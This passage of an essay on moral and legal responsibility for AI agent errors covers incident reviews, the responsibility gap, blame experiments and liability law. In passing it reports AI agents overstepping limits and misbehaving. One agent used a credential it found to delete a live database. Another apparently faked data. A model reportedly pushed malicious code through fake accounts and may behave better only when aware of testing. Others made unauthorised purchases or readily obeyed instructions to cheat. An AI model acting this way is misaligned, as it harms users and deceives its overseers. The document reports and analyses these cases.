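The AI Security Institute's report comes closest to this. The institute describes its own settings as well as the agents' behaviour, and admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented success. But the institute was investigating itself, so it planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has hired METR to investigate separate incidents, in which Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected them. For that investigation, METR can interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period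 of the incidents.

Amazon's internal record is harder to assess. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times' finding that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the briefing note before the meeting. The reference may have been wrong, but a good review would keep it and explain why it was wrong.

Public incident databases can also overstate losses. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin restored the database. Estimates of the loss per error based on such entries would be too high.

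### Changes after the failures

Railway now also delays deletions sent by programs for 48 hours, and there is some evidence that the delay works. A customer later complained that deleted volumes kept appearing, and Railway explained that they were in the 48-hour window (meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The customer had kept repeating the command because they thought it had failed. An agent could make the same mistake and look for another way to delete the data, so the system should show clearly that a deletion is pending.

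The delay covers only whole volumes. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased a database's contents but left its volume in place. Someone replied on the forum that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups.

Amazon's changes rely more on people. After the Kiro outage, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In March the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing any such rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them.

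Neither Amazon's statements nor these reports give outage rates from before and after the extra review began, so they don't show whether it helped. A fall in outages wouldn't prove that it did, because slower reviews also mean fewer changes. Amazon would have to compare the number of serious incidents per change for changes made with and without AI. Sign-off also helps only if reviewers catch errors, and they can tire as they can with any other approval. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, objects that Amazon was laying off the people it would need as reviewers.

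The AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default and is adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. These changes should limit the harm from any model it tests. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this reflects better training or a greater awareness of being tested.

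## Moral responsibility when people set goals instead of choosing actions

Investigators can establish that a loose permission, a missing delay and an agent's choice all contributed to a loss without settling whether anybody deserves blame. Blame ordinarily requires control and knowledge. A person had control if they could have changed the result by acting differently. Ignorance excuses them only if they had no duty to know better. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a driver who causes a crash by running a red light is to blame even if she didn't know the rule, because drivers ought to know it.

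### From choosing an action to supervising one

A clerk who decides a refund sees the request and chooses the outcome. A manager who writes a rule, such as "refund anything returned within 30 days with a receipt", never sees the request, but she can read the rule, work out what it will do in a given case, and correct it. A configurer who tells an agent to "keep customers happy without wasting money" can't predict and correct outcomes this way, because the agent decides how to pursue the goal. A supervisor of the agent sees individual refunds, but only those she has time to review.

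| Person | Control over one wrong refund | Knowledge of it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who decides it | Complete | Sees the request |
| Manager who writes a rule | Through the wording of the rule | Can work out what the rule will do |
| Configurer who sets a goal | Through limits and permissions | Knows the error rate and some kinds of error |
| Supervisor who reviews it | Can stop it if she notices in time | Sees what the display shows |

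The person who configures a refund agent has less control over each refund than a clerk would, but far more over the total. An overgenerous clerk wastes $200 at a time. Raising the agent's limit from $100 to $500 affects thousands of refunds, and the person making that decision usually has days to consider and test it. It is therefore fair to expect more care in that decision than from a clerk in any single refund.

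### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. His argument has four premises:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal use, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't work as specified.
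3. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. People won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that society will face more and more harms that it can't justly attribute to anyone. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually keep waiting times as low as possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

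Many of today's agents run on models that finished training before release, so the developer can test the same model that customers will use. This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it. Matthias also points out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, only infer it from tests, and that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has better information than they do. If a company could supply an expert to verify every machine's results, he adds, it wouldn't need the machines.

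The first premise is more doubtful, because it doesn't specify what a person has to predict. The refund company can't tell which refunds its agent will get wrong, but it knows the agent will get about 100 wrong each week. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote, on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But blame doesn't normally depend on such a guarantee. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway can't predict which car the bricks will hit, but nobody would excuse them for that reason.

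### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

People often deserve blame for something they couldn't control at the time, because an earlier choice of theirs led to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash but chose to drink knowing that he would drive. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the same argument about a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure could cause an accident. Someone who uses a self-driving car likewise knows that it might hit a cyclist, though not when or where.

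This reply covers an error that was foreseeable as a type but not as an instance, because someone knew about the risk and chose to take it. But if taking a known risk were enough to deserve blame, careful drivers would deserve it too, since they know that crashes happen. The drunk driver deserves blame because the risk he took was unreasonable.

Suppose a company's clerks get 2% of refunds wrong, and it replaces them with an agent that gets 1% wrong. The company can foresee about 100 errors a week, but if it tested the agent and corrects the errors it finds, it is hard to say what the company did wrong. The earlier example of the deleted database is different because a recovery system costing $2,000 a year would cut the expected loss by about $470,000 a year. A configurer who knew this and refused to pay for the system would deserve blame when the data disappeared, even though nobody could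 have predicted the day.

Whether people foresaw an error also depends on how broadly one describes its type. Everybody foresaw that "the agent will make mistakes", but hardly anyone foresaw that "the agent will find a token in an unrelated file and use it to delete a live database" before it happened to PocketOS. A reasonable test is whether someone could have worked out from the description which precaution to take. "The agent may use any credential it can reach" passes, because the precaution is to keep powerful credentials out of its reach.

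*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen even the type of harm. Such gaps tend to close over time, because a deployer can't claim ignorance of a failure that others have already reported.

Companies can also make a responsibility gap look larger than it is. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to how people use the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can choose its own principles. Someone who confuses the two can blame a failure on the system's autonomy and look no further, although people chose its training, permissions and where to use it. Medsker and Virmani are right that these choices need examining, but even if there is a human choice behind every failure, some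 of those choices will have been reasonable.

### Setting a goal to avoid knowing

A person may also set a vague goal because they would rather not know how the agent reaches it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they instruct a machine in vague ways. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people were randomly assigned either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it.

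| Method | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

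Turning the dial towards profit has much the same effect as writing a rule to report every 2 as a 6, but it doesn't require anyone to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without telling it how. But the 15% may exaggerate the amount of deliberate lying, because the dial had five settings between its two ends, and a participant who picked one of them may not have decided to misreport any particular roll.

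If a person chooses a vague goal to avoid knowing how it will be met, their ignorance is no excuse, because they arranged it. An investigator can look for signs of this, such as whether a sales manager who told an agent to "hit the retention target" had a bonus that depended on the result, turned down a proposal for clearer limits, or asked not to see the details.

The dial result doesn't carry over to instructions in plain language, which is how people usually direct agents today. When 390 participants wrote their own instructions, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, and outside raters put the share at 40%, both far below the 84–88% who cheated with the dial. Köbis and colleagues also found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from an AI than from a human agent. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, however, they found that people wanted an AI to declare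 82.9% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted a human agent to declare.

The human and AI agents differed more in their compliance than in the instructions they received. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, human agents followed 42% of instructions to cheat fully in the die game, while OpenAI's GPT-4 followed 93%. In the tax game, humans followed 26% and GPT-4 followed 61%. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may refuse more often. But a company that replaces its clerks with an AI agent may lose people who would have refused a dishonest order.

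These experiments measured what people wanted a machine to do, so they provide no evidence about errors that nobody wanted. Someone who writes an honest instruction but forgets to mention gift receipts is different from someone who turns a dial towards profit. The stakes were also only a few cents a roll. The study gives investigators a reason to ask why a goal was vague, but not to assume the reason was discreditable.

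### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control and also apply them to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

They call the first condition *tracking*. The system has to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those facts or reasons changed. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It got good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A refund agent could fail in the same way if it had learned to approve polite requests, and its tests might not reveal this if most honest customers were polite.

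The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person doesn't have to approve each action, but merely being present isn't enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control.

An agent that misreads one gift receipt in every thousand satisfies the tracing condition if whoever configured it knows about this weakness and accepts responsibility for it, even though nobody can predict the next misreading. It is less clear whether the agent satisfies the tracking condition, because it fails to respond to a relevant fact each time it misreads a receipt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that it be reliable enough for its purpose, so their account allows rare errors, but the deployer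 still has to decide how rare they must be.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a responsibility gap between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do, because they haven't had enough training or experience. The gap arises because no one person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for using it.

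This is clearly a failure of control, but people may still be to blame for it. The programmers could have warned the commanders, and the commanders' superiors could have arranged training. If people could escape blame by not feeling responsible, they could neglect a duty and use that neglect as their excuse.

The tracing condition is more useful before a failure. A deployer can ask who knows the agent's weaknesses and who will have to answer for its errors. If an engineer at the developer knows the weaknesses but the head of customer service will have to answer for the errors, the deployer should make sure the head of customer service learns what the engineer knows before the agent starts work.

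### Comparing machines with people

Some harms have no culprit even when only people are involved. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, discusses the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's argument that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. For example, a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has committed no war crime.

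By this standard, the refund agent makes the gap smaller. If the clerks' and the agent's errors are all honest mistakes, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% halves the number of harms that nobody deserves blame for.

Bo replies that armies shouldn't treat the existing gap as inevitable, because calling something a mistake can hide failures in how they select targets. Bo also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate, since people choose the data that trains a system and the system then influences their decisions. There are no good figures on how often soldiers make such errors. The lack of data is less of a problem for a refund company, which can measure the error rates of its clerks and its agent on the same cases.

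Using an agent can even make it easier to find someone who deserves blame. An agent's 100 mistakes may all come from a single misreading that an afternoon of testing would have revealed, while mistakes scattered among fifty clerks may have no common cause.

Blame is harder to divide when many people contribute to a harm, but it doesn't disappear. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers hadn't fitted lights to warn the captain. Several people were at fault, and the difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved. Most of the software agent failures described earlier are of this kind.

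*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a real gap in responsibility might not matter much. Programmers can prevent a repeat by fixing the system, and society can honour victims without punishing anyone, for example through a funeral. A repair doesn't require a culprit, but somebody needs a reason to pay for it, and a customer who has lost money needs that money back. A company can owe both the repair and the compensation without deserving blame, so the victim doesn't have to bear the loss even if nobody is to blame.

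### The moral crumple zone

People often respond to an apparent gap in responsibility by blaming whoever was closest to the error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of its human operator, who had limited control over what happened.

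Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

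In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. Regulators counted an autopilot as working properly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so under their rules only the pilot could have failed.

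Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the operator that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the operators could not have known about the fault unless a patient reported pain, and that investigators had studied the accidents for months before the public heard of them. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame when a failure is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to stop it.

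Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often such cases occur. The official French report on Flight 447 also named the plane's feedback systems and the crew's training among the causes, so the blame was less one-sided than in the American headlines.

### How observers divide blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's account. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

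The results of *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) seem to contradict Awad's. Across four experiments with 1,045 people, participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human driver had, and they gave more blame to the automation and its creators. The two results are compatible, because Liu and Du compared crashes caused by one party, while participants in Awad's study blamed the machine lightly when both were at fault.

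An agent's uncaught error is usually closer to the second situation, since the agent chose the wrong action and the supervisor failed to stop it. If people judge agents as they judge cars, they will put too much blame on the supervisor. They may not, because most people have driven a car and have a view on what a driver should notice, whereas few have reviewed an agent's work.

How much people blame a supervisor also depends on what the AI reported. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked participants to imagine being jurors in a case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided against the radiologist more often if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. The same could happen to someone who reviews refunds. An agent that flags its doubtful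 cases helps the reviewer catch more errors, but it also makes each remaining miss look worse.

In Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), people who saw an AI as having a humanlike mind were more likely to blame it. An agent that apologises and writes that it "panicked" may therefore attract blame that belongs to the people who built it or gave it access.

### When blaming the supervisor is fair

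A supervisor still deserves blame for a missed error if she had the information to recognise it, the time and authority to stop it, and no good reason for failing to do so. Someone who approved a whole queue of refunds without opening it meets this description if she had a minute for each refund and the order history on her screen, but not if she had only four seconds for each.

A supervisor can also be at fault for accepting an impossible job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. A pilot who skips that check may deserve blame even if nothing could have saved the plane once it was in trouble. This is a lot to ask of a junior employee who can't easily refuse the work, but she can tell her manager that four seconds is too short. The manager then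 can't claim not to have known.

A miss is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. Suppose that nine reviewers in ten read every refund and miss 20% of the errors, while the tenth skips half the refunds and misses 60%. If all we know is that a reviewer missed one particular error, the chance that she is the careless kind is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

So the odds are still three to one that she was doing her job properly. An employer who punishes every reviewer who misses an error will mostly punish careful people. To blame her fairly, the employer needs other evidence, such as a log of which refunds she opened or her results on planted errors. The employer should also compare her with other reviewers who had the same time and display.

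The investigation should also cover her manager's choices. If the company paid her by the number of refunds she cleared, it gave her a reason to skip checks. She may still deserve some blame for approving refund requests she hadn't read, but the manager had more time to think about the consequences and more power to change them.

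## When developers and deployers must pay

A customer who loses $200 because of an agent's error bears the loss unless the law gives her grounds to make someone else pay. These grounds differ in how much the agent's good record helps a company defend itself.

### Four grounds for a claim

*Negligence* is the most general ground for liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a Californian bill on AI, explains that the victim must show that the company owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured her. A company breaches the duty if it creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. The victim of an agent's error might point to a spending limit the deployer set too high, or to a weakness the developer knew about but did not fix.

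Courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses between strangers, and many agents that do office work cause only losses of that kind. Customers of the company using the agent may have an easier claim under their contract. If a shop's contract entitles a customer to a refund, the shop owes her the money even if its agent handled her request carefully before wrongly refusing it.

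*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In US law, a cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect, and the manufacturer is liable for injuries the bottle causes even if the factory took every care. If the fault is in the design all the bottles share, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A missing warning can also make a product defective.

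An AI agent's errors don't fit well into the categories of manufacturing defect and design defect. Every customer gets the same model, so nobody has a defective copy, but the developer didn't design the model to give the rare wrong answer either. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that the distinction doesn't fit AI neatly and argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

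*An employer's liability for its workers* covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. The rule doesn't apply directly to an AI agent, which isn't a legal person and can't commit a wrong that its employer would be liable for. In "Employed Algorithms" (2023), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed closing this gap by treating an algorithm as an employee if a company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it.

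A firm is *liable for its statements* when it gives a customer false information that she relies on, or when it spreads a falsehood about someone else. The two best-known rulings on AI errors, from Canada and Germany, both concern this kind of liability.

| Ground | What the victim has to show | Does a low error rate help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care | Yes, if its safeguards were reasonable too |
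| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have been safer | Yes |
| Manufacturing defect | This item departed from its intended design | No |
| Employer's liability | A worker committed a wrong at work | No |
| False statement, where the victim wants it stopped | The statement was false and harmed her | No |

### One mistake or the whole system

The last column matters because a single error looks different in isolation. A lawyer for someone who lost $200 on a refund can say that a 50-cent check would probably have prevented the loss. The company can reply that it didn't know which refund was wrong, so it would have had to check them all, and that this costs more than it saves when the error rate is as low as 0.2%. Both are right, but the lawyer's argument relies on knowing which refund was wrong, and nobody knew that until the error came to light.

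Looking at the whole system doesn't always favour the company. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions that OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation, and that the same failed safeguard might have allowed much larger mistakes. A small unwanted purchase is hardly worth a lawsuit on its own, but as a sign of how the system was working, it is a reason to ask how many other users the safeguard would have failed.

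### The negligence test on the refund example

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

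So far the refund company has borne the cost of its agent's errors. Now suppose the agent also reports suspected fraud to a register that other shops use. Each week it wrongly flags 100 honest customers, and a reviewer catches 80 of these errors. Each of the other 20 errors puts a customer on the register and costs her $200, and she can sue in negligence. For $1,500 a week, the company could buy an extra safeguard that stops half of those 20.

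The safeguard would prevent ten errors, or $2,000 of harm, so reasonable care requires it. Then the company switches to a better agent that makes only 50 errors, and the reviewer still catches 80% of them. The same safeguard now prevents five errors, or $1,000 of harm, and the company can drop it without being negligent.

| Agent | Uncaught errors without the safeguard | Harm the safeguard prevents | Required? | Loss left with victims |
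|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | $2,000 | Yes | $2,000 |
| Better | 10 | $1,000 | No | $2,000 |

The agent is now twice as accurate, but the victims still lose $2,000 a week because the company no longer has the safeguard. The company gets the whole benefit of the better agent, $1,500 a week. This is still efficient, because spending $1,500 to prevent $1,000 of harm would be a waste, but it doesn't compensate the victims.

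Victims may get no compensation from a careless company either. If the company runs the old agent without the safeguard, each of its 20 victims has to show that the safeguard would probably have prevented her loss. The safeguard would have stopped half of the errors, so the chance that it would have prevented her loss is 50%, and the usual standard requires more than 50%. On those figures alone, every claim fails. If the safeguard would have stopped 60% of the errors, every claim succeeds, and the company pays $4,000 for $2,400 of harm that its carelessness caused.

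Better evidence would help. A company that has kept its logs can run an automated safeguard on the 20 cases and see which ones it stops, but nobody can find out afterwards how attentive a human reviewer would have been. Herbosch points out that courts have faced the same problem in medical cases, where it can be uncertain whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some courts award part of the damages for the lost chance of recovery. Here, each of the 20 victims would receive half of their loss.

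The formula's result is also only as accurate as the catch rate used in it. A deployer may say that a person approved every action, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A court that assumed the reviewer was attentive would overestimate how much protection the review provided. Few judges or juries do this arithmetic explicitly. Many simply ask what a reasonable company would have done, so a deployer that has a person review every refund may look more careful than its results justify.

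### Strict liability and the amount of automation

Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm its agent causes. It would still buy the safeguard for the old agent, because $1,500 for the safeguard plus $2,000 for the remaining errors is less than the $4,000 it would otherwise pay. It would still drop the safeguard for the better agent. In theory, then, both rules lead to the same care but differ in who bears the remaining $2,000.

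In practice, a strictly liable company has more reason to look for cheaper precautions. If its engineers could stop the same five errors for $800, the company would save $200 a week. Under negligence, the company needs to worry about the $800 precaution only if a victim's lawyer is likely to discover it and convince a court that it would have worked.

In "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980), the economist Steven Shavell identified another difference between the two rules. The harm from an activity depends on how carefully people do it and how much they do it. A court can decide whether a driver was speeding, but it rarely asks whether the trip was worth making. Under negligence, drivers who take reasonable care don't pay for the accidents they still cause, so they have too little reason to drive less.

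The better agent, run without the extra safeguard, causes an average of $0.20 of harm per refund. Suppose the company could also use the agent to screen 3,000 small purchases a week that nobody screened before, earning $0.10 on each, with the same average harm. Under negligence, the company goes ahead, gains $300 a week and leaves honest customers with $600 of losses. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $600, so it doesn't start. This matters for agents because each extra action costs so little that a company may automate work it would never have paid a clerk to do.

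Part of Shavell's argument favours negligence. If victims always receive full compensation, they have less reason to limit their own exposure. A software firm that knew a developer would pay for any lost data might not keep a second backup. Courts can reduce the firm's damages if it was careless, but they are no better at judging how much a victim should have used an agent than at judging how much a company should have automated. Shavell showed that no ordinary liability rule leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity. Strict liability is therefore most attractive when victims could have done little to avoid the harm, as with honest customers listed on a fraud register.

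### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim its reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. Another page of the website said he couldn't, and the airline refused him the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

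Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the website, saying he had no reason to check one part against another.

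The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, so in principle Air Canada could have defended itself by showing that it took reasonable care. But the airline didn't tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it used, so the ruling leaves open how a company with test results, a low error rate and a record of corrections would fare. It is also a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and the chatbot only answered a question. Still, courts elsewhere are unlikely to accept Air Canada's argument, which would have let any company escape liability by automating its customer service.

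### The Munich ruling on AI summaries

A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026, ordering Google to stop showing false claims about two connected publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). When users typed one company's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for a scam. The summary then began with "yes" and described subscription traps and dubious bills, but it had mixed up the publishers with other firms. The first source it gave was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

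German law has long protected search engines from liability for the pages they list until somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. Google asked for the same protection for its AI summary. LG München I refused because the summary evaluated the results in its own words and included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court treated these as Google's own statements, since Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. It added that people need search results to navigate the internet but can manage without a summary of them.

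Google also argued that users could follow the links to check the summary, and that they knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable because many people read nothing else. The summary made sense by itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to read all the links.

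That last point applies to most of what agents do. People use agents to avoid doing the work themselves. A developer that advertises the time its product saves is in a weak position if it relies on users to spend that time checking the agent's work.

Security Management reports that Google will appeal and that it defended the accuracy of "the overwhelming majority" of its summaries. Google may well be right about that, but the publishers wanted an order against particular false statements, for which German law requires no fault. The court could grant it regardless of how often Google's AI is wrong, as a newspaper can't keep printing a falsehood just because the rest of the page is accurate. If the publishers had asked for damages, they would normally have had to show fault, and Google's error rate and safeguards would have become relevant.

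The ruling is also less severe than it may appear. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000, but the order covers only these statements. The court did not decide whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained, first by email and then through Google's online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later. It could have compared the summary with its sources in that time, but according to the court it never did.

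Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a pattern in the German decisions. In September 2025, a Hamburg court held a company liable for a chatbot's fabrication, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that competition law could make a company liable for its AI's statements. In May 2026, a court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry much more weight than any of these. These cases concern statements, so a court dealing with an agent's unauthorised payment would have to extend their reasoning. The point about control would still apply easily, since the company chose the agent and gave it access to the account.

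### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or company. If PocketOS sued the developer of its coding agent in California, the developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent had decided on its own to delete the database, but it could argue that Railway's tokens were too powerful and that PocketOS had left one in a file.

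TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. In its view, the bill removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

The final text supports that reading, under which AB 316 changes little. The committee's analysis also quotes a hope that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the law expressly permits evidence about foreseeability. A developer can't argue that the agent did it, but it may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this. That argument could defeat a negligence claim just as completely, though it would at least require the court to consider what people knew.

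### The EU's new product rules

The EU has rewritten its strict liability rules for products. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still applies to older products.

The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the developer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. A developer can't escape liability because a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update under the developer's control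 or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

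This helps with victims' main practical problem, which is that the developer and the deployer hold the logs. It doesn't settle whether one error makes a product defective, which courts will have to decide. Nobody expects an agent to be perfect, so a developer can argue that an agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A claimant might reply that deleting a user's photographs when asked to rename them is an obvious malfunction, however rarely it happens.

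The directive also excludes most of the losses in the examples so far. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover data used for professional purposes or property used exclusively for them, and only individuals can claim. A family that loses its photographs to an agent could claim, unless it can recover them for free. PocketOS couldn't, because it is a company and lost business data. Somebody whose agent sends $2,000 to the wrong account couldn't either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

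In most cases the directive makes the developer liable as the manufacturer. A deployer becomes liable if it substantially modifies the product or sells it under its own name. Otherwise the victim of a careless deployer must rely on national law.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law. The German cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. A victim can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, she would have to persuade a court to interpret the old law in line with the new rules.

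The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal from the European Commission in 2022, would have covered more of these losses. It dealt with negligence and similar claims, and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but gives victims no claim for damages.

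### The dispute in Washington

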